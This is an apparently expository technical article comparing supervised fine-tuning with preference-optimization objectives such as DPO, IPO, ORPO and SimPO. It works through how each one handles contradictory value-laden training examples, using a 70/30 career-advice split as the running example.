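# Supervised fine-tuning as a baseline for value alignment, and the problem of contradictory training signals

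## Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and contradictory data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example answers, which makes the model more likely to produce those answers and similar ones. Developers normally use it as the first step in turning a model that merely continues text into an assistant. Value alignment researchers, who try to make a model's judgements match those of a person, group or written set of principles, also use it as a baseline, the simple method that a new method has to beat. The newer methods mostly learn from comparisons between answers, and a common argument for them is that imitation works badly when the examples disagree. For instance, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* that most SFT techniques assume stable and consistent human preferences, when in fact preferences shift with the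 context.

Training signals are contradictory when examples train a model to give incompatible answers to the same prompt or to equivalent prompts. For example, suppose a developer trains a model on 100 answers to the question "Should I leave a steady job for a start-up?" Seventy of the answers are cautious (stay, or at least wait) and thirty are bold (leave), but all of them are fluent and sensible.

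It isn't obvious how the model should answer the question after training. It could give cautious advice seven times in ten, give it every time, or vary it with who is asking. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Copying the proportions in the data is clearly wrong in that case, but it is at least defensible for a question of temperament like the start-up one. Whether SFT "fails" on the 100 answers therefore depends partly on what the developer wanted.

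### A model as a distribution over answers

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software that runs the model draws one token, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so a model defines a probability distribution over answers *y* for each prompt *x*, which papers write as π(*y* | *x*). For the start-up question, one can sort the answers into cautious and bold, leave out the noncommittal ones, and describe the model by one number, the probability of a cautious answer.

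How that number shows up in a test depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when it is low. Suppose the answer is a single token, as when a model picks option A or option B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.7. At a temperature of 0.7, which is the setting that Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) chose in *Value Drifts*, the model would pick A about 77% of the time. At 0.1, the setting of Wang and colleagues, it would pick A about 99.98% of the time, and a model with a 70/30 split would look like one with a settled view. (For long answers, which Bhatia and colleagues sample, the arithmetic is messier, but low temperatures push in the same direction.)

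### Demonstrations and comparisons

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, defines SFT as training a pretrained model on pairs of a prompt and an answer with the next-token-prediction loss. This is the same objective as in pretraining, applied to desired answers. Each example raises the probability of its own answer, token by token. Since probabilities sum to one, other answers must become less likely overall, but the data doesn't label any of them as bad.

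In preference data, an annotator, human or machine, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. This produces a contrastive pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Training on such judgements is called preference optimization. One method uses a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answer annotators would choose and scores answers accordingly. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model (usually the SFT model).

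Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops both the separate reward model and the sampling. It trains directly on the contrastive pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as alignment in "a supervised learning-like fashion". That seems fair, since to an engineer DPO looks a lot like SFT on a dataset that also includes a rejected answer for each prompt.

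*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which made the usual order of the stages familiar. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts, and the developers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the developers trained the model with PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

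This order is still used, though the stages have grown. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with gains at each stage. In the last stage, a fixed rule, such as a check on a numerical answer, replaces the reward model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the first two stages of the same recipe, using 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 contrastive pairs. Not every recipe includes DPO. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists SFT followed directly by large-scale reinforcement learning for the agentic side of its model (coding, search, tool use). A fixed rule can't check career advice, so questions of value are mostly left to SFT and preference training.

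### What counts as a value

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "value alignment" broadly to mean fitting a model's principles and worldview to human ethics. It separates this from preference alignment, which covers matters such as tone, and safety alignment, which sets hard limits on harmful output. Experimenters need something they can count, so the relevant studies record either the option a model picks in a dilemma or the stance it takes on a value-laden question.

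*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) treats a value as a function that selects one of two actions in each dilemma. Two values conflict in a dilemma if they select different actions. Wang and colleagues use dilemmas with two to five options and label each option with one side of an axis, such as risk-taking or risk-averse. A language model generated the labels, and human annotators who checked a sample of 200 dilemmas agreed with 98.29% of the labels.

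Bhatia and colleagues measure a model's stance by asking it 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. They sample five answers to each question and use GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. They then represent the model's value on a topic as three average probabilities, one for each stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand and found 92% agreement.

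Both definitions concern behaviour, and neither requires a model to have anything like a conviction. A model can also meet one definition without meeting the other. Zeng and Mai (2026) use a benchmark in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* that is designed to detect such mismatches. It records a model's stated level of agreement with a value, then makes the model choose between an action that fits the value and one that doesn't. A model might recommend caution in free text and still pick the bold option from a list, so a result on one measure is only weak evidence about the other.

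### Four baselines called SFT

Rafailov and colleagues call fine-tuning on human demonstrations the most straightforward approach to preference learning, and the reasons for using SFT as a baseline are mostly practical. SFT needs no rejected answers, and it normally comes before preference optimization, so anyone who has run preference optimization probably has an SFT model to compare against. It also takes less compute. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the final model with PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. However, Rafailov and colleagues note that expert demonstrations are often harder to collect than relative judgements. For example, most people could pick the better of two pieces of career advice more easily than they could write a good one.

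Contractors wrote demonstrations specifically for InstructGPT's SFT set. Papers on values often build the set from other material, and at least four different baselines are called SFT. The table shows what each would mean for the start-up question.

| Baseline | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | Annotators compare a cautious with a bold answer 100 times, and the cautious one wins 70 times. The model imitates the 100 winners and never sees the losers. |
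| Single-value SFT | Only the 70 cautious answers, or only the 30 bold ones. |
| Pooled SFT | All 100 answers, mixed together, with the prompt unchanged. |
| Conditional SFT | All 100 answers, with a line in each prompt such as "I prefer to avoid risk" or "I enjoy taking risks". |

Rafailov and colleagues use SFT on chosen responses, which they call "Preferred-FT". Their dialogue experiment had no existing SFT model, so they trained the reference model for DPO the same way. Liu and colleagues use single-value SFT for 66 values. For each one, they generate 5,000 prompts, sample answers that lean towards the value, and discard those that don't reflect it. Wang and colleagues fine-tune on each side of a conflict separately and also on both sides together. They call the extra line in conditional SFT a preference descriptor, and their own method depends on it.

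These differences determine what a comparison can show. Single-value SFT contains no contradiction, so if a model trained on cautious answers scores badly at giving bold ones, the training has worked. Conditional SFT removes the contradiction by changing the prompts, provided the descriptors are accurate. Only pooled SFT, and SFT on chosen responses where the annotators disagreed, expose a model to contradictory examples. In the table, both have the same mixture of 70 cautious and 30 bold answers and differ only in how the developer obtained it.

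### Where contradictions come from

People often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and had detailed instructions. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts disagreements between annotators by cause, and some of the causes are mundane, such as one person liking a long answer where another likes a short one.

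In other cases, everybody might agree if they knew the circumstances. Someone with two years' savings should perhaps get the bold answer about the start-up, and someone with a new mortgage the cautious one. If the prompt mentions neither fact, two good answers look like a contradiction. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls the missing information hidden context. Preference learning tacitly assumes that the input contains everything the annotators used to judge the answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe a real case in which their contractors could not see where an output would be used. Toxic text from a chatbot does harm, but the same text may help someone build a toxicity detector.

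Even a single annotator with full information can give contradictory labels when two principles conflict within one answer, as helpfulness and harmlessness do when a user requests something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, then asked their contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Although each rule is clear, a dataset that mixed labels from both would contain opposite verdicts on the same request.

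Some labels are just wrong. Zeng and Mai merged three collections of moral judgements into one training set. In one part of the ETHICS dataset, the label 1 means that an act is morally wrong, while the other parts use the opposite convention. Zeng and Mai noticed this and flipped the labels. Otherwise, the merged set would have labelled acts as acceptable in one place and wrong in another, and this contradiction would not have reflected any person's actual view.

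Each of these cases calls for a different response. A developer can correct a wrong label, add the missing context to the prompt, or settle a clash of principles with a priority rule. Where people really do disagree, somebody has to decide whose view counts, or build models that different groups can condition on their own preferences, an option Ouyang and colleagues suggest. But a developer can't tell from the 100 answers why they split 70 to 30, and the training loss is the same whatever the reason. Collecting several judgements per comparison would help. For InstructGPT, however, most comparisons had only one annotator because of cost, so the developers could not see where their contractors disagreed.

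### Two meanings of "paired"

Work on contradictory data uses "paired" in two senses. A contrastive pair consists of the start-up question, a chosen answer (say, the cautious one) and a rejected answer (the bold one). A conflict pair contains the same question twice, with a different answer each time, and neither answer counts as a mistake. The cautious answer comes with the descriptor "I prefer to avoid risk", and the bold answer comes with "I enjoy taking risks".

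Wang and colleagues train on conflict pairs and call their method Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning. At one point they describe their examples as "scenario-conditioned contrastive pairs", which wrongly suggests pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Their results add to the confusion by listing DPO under the heading "Pair Preference". There, DPO learns from both sides of a conflict and also needs a rejected answer for every chosen one, so "pair" has both meanings.

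A contrastive pair need not involve opposed values. If both answers advise caution and one is better written, the pair carries information only about style. Bhatia and colleagues use the term "value gap" for the difference between the values expressed in the chosen and rejected answers. Pairs with such a gap can be hard to find in ready-made data. Liu and colleagues searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one answer clearly fits a given value better than the other. They wanted 4,000 pairs per value, and had to drop 17 of their 66 values because the datasets contained too few.

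Contradiction also takes a different form in each format. Contrastive pairs contradict each other when annotators rank the answers in opposite orders, for example preferring the cautious answer in 70 pairs and the bold one in 30. A conflict pair contains two opposite answers, but they don't contradict each other as long as the descriptors stay in the prompts. Without the descriptors, training on these pairs is the same as pooled SFT on an even split, with one cautious and one bold answer to every question.

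## Theory: what supervised fine-tuning does with contradictory examples

SFT minimizes the cross-entropy loss, and for the 100 start-up answers one can work out by hand where that leads. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, write the loss as

−(1/*N*) Σ log π(*y* | *x*)

where the sum runs over the *N* examples. Each example contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer. An answer with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.693, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. (These figures are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

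### The lowest possible loss

Let *p* be the probability of a cautious answer. Seventy examples contribute −ln *p* each and thirty contribute −ln(1 − *p*), so the average is

*L*(*p*) = −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The derivative, −0.7/*p* + 0.3/(1 − *p*), is zero at *p* = 0.7. The loss there is 0.611 nats, and neither a larger model nor longer training can lower it. This minimum is the entropy of a 70/30 split, which is the uncertainty about the next answer that remains even when the proportions are known. Favoring the majority answer more heavily increases the loss. At *p* = 0.9 it is 0.765, which is higher than the 0.693 of a coin flip.

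The calculation treats all cautious answers as one answer, but it carries over to full texts. Suppose the 100 answers all differ and the model memorizes them, giving each a probability of 1%. The loss is then ln 100, or 4.605 nats, of which 0.611 comes from the stance and 3.994 from the wording. The cautious answers still have a total probability of 70%, but each one is only as likely as any bold answer, so a test that compared one cautious text with one bold text would show no preference.

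Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoids this problem when testing whether networks copy frequencies. The training data contained each of 5,000 maths problems twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced, so a model copying the frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of exactly 50%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's probability was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size, and between 46.7% and 49.3% on problems where all solutions had the same length. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution a probability of 59.0%, though smaller models showed no such preference.

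Copying the frequencies therefore seems a decent approximation when both sides of a contradiction are systematic. One false rule was an exception. It corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, and left the correct solution with 55.6%. Cautious and bold advice are presumably both systematic, but small models trained from scratch on maths are very different from an assistant that gives career advice.

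### The gradient for one example

A network doesn't set *p* directly. It computes a score *z*, called a logit, and converts it with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Each training example then moves *z* by an amount proportional to the gradient, which for this loss takes a very simple form:

gradient = *p* − label

with a label of 1 for a cautious answer and 0 for a bold one. Training moves *z* in the opposite direction to the gradient. If the model starts at *p* = 0.5, every cautious example has a gradient of −0.5 and raises *z*, while every bold example has a gradient of +0.5 and lowers it by the same amount. The average over all 100 examples is *p* − 0.7, or −0.2 at the start, so *z* rises.

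At *p* = 0.7 the average gradient is zero, because the 70 cautious examples have gradients of −0.3 each, totaling −21, and the 30 bold ones have gradients of +0.7 each, totaling +21. Each bold example has a larger gradient because the model gives it less probability. The individual gradients are still nonzero, so if training continues one example at a time, *p* keeps jittering around 0.7, and the jitter shrinks only as the learning rate does.

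The curve *L* is also convex in *z* (its second derivative, *p*(1 − *p*), is always positive), so it has no second minimum where training could get stuck. Fernando and colleagues prove convexity for a more general model that scores any number of answers using fixed features of the prompt and answer. They note that their description is exact when only the output layer is trainable. Real fine-tuning usually changes the features as well, and they expect the description to remain informative in that case.

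### Sampling and greedy decoding

Sampling from the finished model at a temperature of 1 gives users cautious advice 70% of the time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives them cautious advice every time, assuming a single token determines whether the advice is cautious. It would do the same if the model favored caution 51/49 or 99/1.

Greedy decoding can even pick the minority view when answers are long. Suppose the 70 cautious answers begin with seven different words, ten answers per word, and all 30 bold answers begin with "Go". The most probable first token is then "Go", at 30%, and the model continues with bold advice. So the result of a greedy test on a model trained on contradictory data may depend more on how the examples were worded than on how many were on each side.

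### Adding a preference descriptor

In conditional SFT, the cautious and the bold examples have different prompts, so each group has its own target. The optimal probability of a cautious answer is 1 after the risk-averse descriptor and 0 after the risk-taking one, and the lowest possible loss drops from 0.611 to zero. Wang and colleagues use a loss of this form, with a separate weight for each side of the conflict.

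The better a descriptor predicts the answer, the more it lowers the floor. If one answer in ten contradicted its descriptor, the targets would be 0.9 and 0.1 and the floor would be 0.325 nats. If the descriptors had nothing to do with the answers, the floor would stay at 0.611. For example, "I prefer to avoid risk" doesn't predict how two cautious people's answers will differ when one has savings and the other has a mortgage. The loss also doesn't determine what the model should do when a user gives no descriptor, because every training prompt included one.

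The idea is older than the recent work on value conflicts. In the NVIDIA paper *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) conditioned answers on numerical attributes. They took seven of the human ratings in the Open Assistant conversations, including quality, humor and toxicity, and converted them to a scale of 0 to 9. They trained one model to predict these ratings and used it to label other data, including 348,600 conversations from a public preference dataset. They then fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter model to produce each answer given the prompt and the ratings. Finally, they sampled new answers with quality set to 9, rated those too, and fine-tuned again. Users can set the attributes in the finished model's prompt.

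One comparison by Dong and colleagues isolates the effect of the ratings. A model fine-tuned on all the Open Assistant conversations without ratings reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's score on 80 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the grader. Adding the human ratings to the prompts raised this to 96.2%, a big gain from the same answers. However, they acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, and their final model's answers were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's. The contradictions in this data were mostly between good and bad answers, which is an easier case than a contradiction between two defensible values.

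Their toxicity test comes closer to testing a value, and control was weaker there. On 100 provocative prompts, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased the average toxicity score, as measured by an automatic classifier, from 0.063 to 0.104. The score rose at every step, but this looks more like a small shift, whereas in the theory a descriptor can switch an answer on or off.

Later papers report related problems. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM method doesn't explicitly enforce that answers match the requested attributes, and describes a second version that adds a training step to enforce this. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM that differed from the original in both labelling and training drifted far from the SFT model and reached a very large perplexity, meaning that its text had become very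 improbable. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses SteerLM-style SFT as a baseline for a model that already receives conditioning signals in pretraining.

### Does SFT average values?

SFT on contradictory data averages the frequencies of the conflicting answers, not their content. If 70% of the examples give cautious advice and 30% give bold advice, the model at the optimum gives each kind at the same rate. It never recommends a compromise, such as working on the start-up at weekends, unless some example did. Criticism of SFT on contradictory data tends to conflate several claims, and the vaguest of them, that "SFT averages the values", doesn't distinguish frequencies from content.

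Minimizing squared error would produce a compromise between contradictory examples, but the cross-entropy loss used to train language models to output probabilities over tokens does not. Suppose a model had to output a risk score from 0 to 10, and 70% of the scores in its training data were a cautious 2 while the other 30% were a bold 9. The output that minimized squared error would be 4.1, a score that appears nowhere in the data. Perhaps this is what people have in mind when they talk about averaging.

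Limited capacity can cause real averaging, though. Suppose there is a second question with as many examples as the first, but only 10% of its answers are cautious. A model that can tell the questions apart learns a 70% probability of caution for the first and 10% for the second. If the model has to use the same logit for both, it learns 40%, which is wrong for both. Similarly, a model that failed to learn how the end of an answer depends on its beginning could attach a bold conclusion to a cautious opening. Neither failure follows from the loss, and both can occur even if no one disagrees about how to answer any given question.

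### Do opposing gradients cancel?

The gradients from contradictory examples do cancel, but on the start-up data they cancel completely only at *p* = 0.7, where training is supposed to stop. Before that point, the majority examples outweigh the minority and move the model. If the split were 50/50 and the model started at 50/50, the gradients would cancel from the outset and its stance wouldn't change, because it would already match the data.

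Gradients also cancel only on the features where the opposing examples disagree. If all 100 answers are polite and well organized, their gradients on those features point the same way and add up. The same effect appears when each example includes a descriptor. Suppose the logit of the cautious answer is *z* = *a* + *bd*, where *d* is +1 for "I prefer to avoid risk" and −1 for "I enjoy taking risks". If *a* and *b* start at zero and the model trains on one cautious and one bold example, the gradients for *a* are −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel. The gradients for *b* are both −0.5, so they add up. The two examples therefore teach the model to use the descriptor without changing its general tendency *a*.

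So cancellation follows from the loss only when the prompts are identical. When the prompts are only similar, cancellation depends on how many parameters they share. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, studied similar prompts in datasets with factual answers. They searched for similar questions with contradictory labels and asked other language models to judge the labels. If one label was wrong, they deleted that example. If both were right, they kept both examples but in separate training batches. Accuracy on mixed datasets rose by 2.5 to 2.9 points across four models.

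It isn't clear what caused this gain. Separate batches don't change the average gradient much over a full pass through the data, and deleting wrong labels would presumably help by itself. But Xue and colleagues report that their procedure beat simply deleting every flagged example. They also found that models failed to reproduce about 15% of their own training examples after the loss had converged. With contradictory data, some of these failures are unavoidable even when training succeeds. A model at the optimum for the start-up question will reproduce none of the 30 bold examples if greedy decoding picks the cautious answer.

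### Do later examples overwrite earlier ones?

The loss is a sum, so it doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Overwriting therefore has to come from the training procedure. It is easy to produce in the one-logit model by training on the same 100 examples in different orders, with *p* starting at 0.5, a step size of 0.1, and a single pass. With the 70 cautious examples first and the 30 bold ones last, *p* ends at about 0.46. With the bold ones first, it ends at about 0.83. If the examples are well mixed, it ends at about 0.68, still approaching 0.70. If training continued on bold examples alone, *p* would eventually approach zero, regardless of how many cautious examples came before.

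The size of the effect depends on how long the model sees only one side, and the damage comes from long blocks. Wang and colleagues show that taking one step on each side in turn differs from taking a single joint step on both by an order-dependent term proportional to the square of the learning rate. In the one-logit model at *p* = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, this term is 0.00125, while each individual step moves the logit by 0.05. Strict alternation is therefore nearly the same as joint training here, at least over one pair.

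Fernando and colleagues prove a stronger result about blocks, but for SFT and DPO rather than for two values. They consider a developer who trains with DPO on one dataset, then with SFT on another, and wants to minimize a weighted average of the two losses. For some datasets, a constant gap between this average and its lowest achievable value remains after any sufficiently long training. Their proof uses a model with a single parameter, which DPO pushes down and SFT pushes up. With equal weights, the gap is at least 0.257. The two datasets have no prompts in common, so they conflict only because their prompts share a parameter.

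Their remedy is to pick one of the two losses at random for each training step. The gap then shrinks towards zero at a rate of log *T*/√*T* for *T* steps. This half of the analysis assumes only convex losses and bounded gradients, so it should also apply to two SFT losses, one for the cautious examples and one for the bold ones. In that case, picking a cautious example with probability 0.7 and a bold one with probability 0.3 is ordinary pooled SFT on shuffled data.

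The theory assumes a convex problem, but the experimental results are consistent with it. On Llama 3 8B, models trained in sequence won 57% to 66% of comparisons against the answers in a preference dataset, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, while models trained with random alternation won 86% to 88%. Scores on a general knowledge test differed by less than three points. Xue and colleagues saw a smaller effect within SFT itself. Shuffling their mixed datasets and giving extra weight to material that the model was losing raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points. The effect was larger on the earliest data, where a measure of overlap with reference summaries rose from 0.41 to 0.53. None of these experiments used opposite values. Overwriting would probably be worse in that case, because the later examples directly contradict the earlier ones.

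### Does SFT have a signal against bad answers?

Dong and colleagues argue that SFT alone doesn't let a model distinguish good answers from bad ones. Training on one answer makes others less likely overall, but the loss doesn't take their quality into account.

Suppose the model gives the cautious answer 50% probability, a sensible bold answer 30%, and a reckless one (resign today, tell nobody) 20%. One SFT step on the cautious answer lowers the logits of the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2. The sensible bold answer's logit falls more, so the odds between the two shift slightly toward the reckless one. A developer who wanted the opposite would have to supply some sensible bold examples or a label marking the reckless answer as bad.

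This follows from the loss when each answer has its own logit. In a real network, answers share parameters, so training on one can raise the probability of similar answers, including bad ones. Researchers have measured this effect for rejected answers. But sharing parameters can also help. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 6,615 questions with only their correct answers raised its accuracy on other multiple-choice questions from 60% to 66%. The model got better at avoiding wrong options without training on any, although explicit negative examples helped it separate right from wrong answers more sharply.

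When values contradict each other, it is often unclear whether a negative signal is appropriate. SteerLM's ratings and DPO's rejected answers can both provide one, but someone has to decide that an answer is bad and not just a minority view.

### When a 70/30 mixture is the right answer

One could object that this isn't a failure of SFT. If 70% of people would advise caution and 30% would not, a model that answers in those proportions represents them faithfully, and matching those proportions is also what minimizes the cross-entropy loss. Some researchers train models to match the distribution of opinions in a population, and by their standard a model that always gave the majority view would fail.

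This objection seems correct, but it depends on conditions that fine-tuning doesn't guarantee. The examples have to represent the population, and examples from a small team of contractors like InstructGPT's may not. The developer also has to sample at a temperature of 1, and any training after SFT has to preserve the proportions.

There is some reason to doubt the last two for the models people use. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers in 96 categories from 105 models. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 63% of the total. It would have made up 12% if the models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text. For deserts, 99% of the answers were "Sahara". These are word choices, not values, and most such models have gone through several stages of training, so the result can't show what SFT contributed. But it does suggest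 that we shouldn't expect a finished assistant to reproduce the proportions in its training data.

A model that perfectly reproduces the mixture of answers in its training data is what a developer needs to simulate a survey, but it can give individuals worse advice than a model that always repeats the majority view. Suppose that cautious advice is right for 70% of the people who ask about the start-up and bold advice for the other 30%, and that the model can't tell the two groups apart. If it advises caution 70% of the time and boldness 30% of the time, it gives the right advice to 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it always advises caution, it is right for 70%. With an accurate descriptor in every prompt, it could be right for everyone.

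## Theory: what paired objectives do with the same examples

Suppose 100 annotators compare a cautious and a bold answer to the start-up question, and 70 of them choose the cautious one. SFT on the chosen responses teaches a model to give cautious advice 70% of the time. DPO on the same votes can also produce 70%, or it can produce 99.98%. The difference comes mostly from one parameter, as a short derivation shows.

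### From votes to rewards

DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score, called a reward. In this model, the probability that an annotator prefers the cautious answer over the bold one is σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), where the margin *m* is the cautious answer's reward minus the bold answer's. This is the same function that turns a logit into a probability. Because the probability depends only on *m*, adding the same amount to both rewards does not change it.

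Developers fit the rewards by minimizing the cross-entropy on the votes. With 70 votes against 30, the average loss is

−0.7 ln σ(*m*) − 0.3 ln σ(−*m*)

Since σ(−*m*) = 1 − σ(*m*), this is the SFT loss with σ(*m*) in place of *p*. It has the same minimum of 0.611 nats, at σ(*m*) = 0.7, so the best margin is ln(7/3), or 0.847. A reward model therefore also copies frequencies, but they are the frequencies of annotators' votes, and a further step has to turn them into a rule for answering.

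### From rewards to answers

In the reinforcement-learning version, this step maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. If π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, the KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the answers that π produces. It is zero when the two models are identical, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

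With only two answers, let *p* be the trained model's probability of a cautious answer and *p*₀ the reference model's. If the bold answer has a reward of zero, the objective is

*pm* − β[*p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))]

and setting its derivative to zero gives

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) + *m*/β

The optimal log-odds of caution are the reference model's log-odds plus the margin divided by β. For any number of answers, each answer's optimal probability is proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) e^(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward. Computing the constant of proportionality requires summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible for text.

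Rafailov and colleagues avoid the constant by solving the equation for the reward. An answer's reward is β ln(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one contrastive pair:

−ln σ(β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

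The expression inside σ is the margin *m* written in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

### What DPO does with a 70/30 vote

The best margin depends only on the votes and is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847 for any β. The model's log-odds of a cautious answer must therefore rise by 0.847/β from the reference, which multiplies the odds by (7/3)^(1/β).

If the reference model gives each answer half the time, β = 1 produces odds of 7 to 3, or 70% cautious answers. At β = 0.5, 84.5% of answers are cautious. At β = 0.1, the odds are (7/3)^10, or about 4,784 to 1, and 99.98% of answers are cautious. If the vote had been 50/50, the best margin would have been zero and the model would have matched the reference model at every β.

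Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO's gradient weights each pair by how wrongly the model's implied rewards order it. At the start of training, the reward margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the 70 cautious votes outweigh the 30 bold ones. When the margin reaches 0.847, each cautious vote has a weight of 0.3 and each bold vote 0.7, so the two sides balance (70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7). SFT reaches this balance when the model gives cautious answers 70% of the time, but DPO reaches it when the implied rewards predict a 70% vote for caution, which at β = 0.1 requires the model to almost stop giving bold answers.

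A real training run may not get that far. In the one-logit model, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 makes the distance ten times longer and the initial gradient ten times smaller, so getting there takes about 100 times as many steps at the same learning rate. But a log-ratio of 8.47 is less extreme than it may seem for long texts, since it averages about 0.085 nats per token over a 100-token answer.

The result of DPO also depends on the reference model. If that model comes from SFT on chosen responses, as in the dialogue experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, it already gives cautious advice 70% of the time before DPO begins. DPO at β = 1 then multiplies the odds of 7 to 3 by another 7/3, which raises the share of cautious advice to 84.5%. In effect, the same annotator votes are counted twice, once in SFT and once in DPO. If the reference model instead gave cautious advice only 10% of the time, DPO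 at β = 1 would raise this to just 20.6%, even though 70% of the annotators wanted caution.

All of this assumes that the model treats the 100 pairs as one repeated question. If the pairs instead contain 200 different texts, each pair has a single vote and is therefore unanimous. A network with enough capacity can memorize every vote, and the loss can approach zero as the margin for each pair grows without limit. In that limit, the 100 losing texts lose all their probability, but the loss doesn't determine how that probability is divided among the 70 cautious winners and the 30 bold winners.

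### IPO and a limit on unanimous votes

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023 to address the case where all annotators agree. In that case, the optimal DPO margin is infinite for any β, and the penalty for leaving the reference has no effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO can converge to always giving the same answer because it lacks the regularization that a separately trained reward model provides.

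IPO maximizes the probability of winning a comparison, with a KL penalty weighted by τ. Its loss for one pair is a squared error:

(ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] − 1/(2τ))²

Let *h* be the change in the log-odds of caution relative to the reference. A vote for the cautious answer has a target of +1/(2τ) for *h*, and a vote for the bold answer has a target of −1/(2τ). Squared error is smallest at the average of the targets, so if a fraction *q* of the annotators choose caution, the optimum is

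*h* = (2*q* − 1)/(2τ)

IPO therefore averages the target log-ratios of contradictory examples, not the content of their advice. With *q* = 0.7 and τ = 0.1, *h* is 2, and a model trained from an evenly split reference gives cautious answers 88% of the time. The table compares IPO with the other objectives for several vote splits, using the same reference.

| Votes for caution | SFT on chosen responses, or DPO at β = 1 | DPO at β = 0.1 | IPO at τ = 0.1 |
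|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | 88.1% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.99% | 98.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

At these settings, both DPO and IPO exaggerate the majority, but DPO does so much more abruptly. No single τ makes IPO reproduce the votes, because turning a 70% vote into 70% cautious answers requires a τ of 0.236, and turning a 90% vote into 90% cautious answers requires 0.182.

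The limit is a drawback when the reference model is badly wrong. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still assign the rejected answer a higher probability. At τ = 0.1, even a unanimous vote multiplies the odds by only e^5, or about 148. If the reference model gave the bold answer odds of 200 to 1, the trained model would still give it slightly better than even odds.

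### ORPO and SimPO

Two later objectives drop the reference model. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a comparison to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer:

−ln π(chosen) − λ ln σ(ln[odds(chosen)/odds(rejected)])

The odds of an answer are *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. (The SFT term is usually an average per token as well.) Simple preference optimization (SimPO) has no SFT term. It compares the average log-probability per token, *A*, of the two answers, and demands that the chosen one win by a margin γ:

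−ln σ(β*A*(chosen) − β*A*(rejected) − γ)

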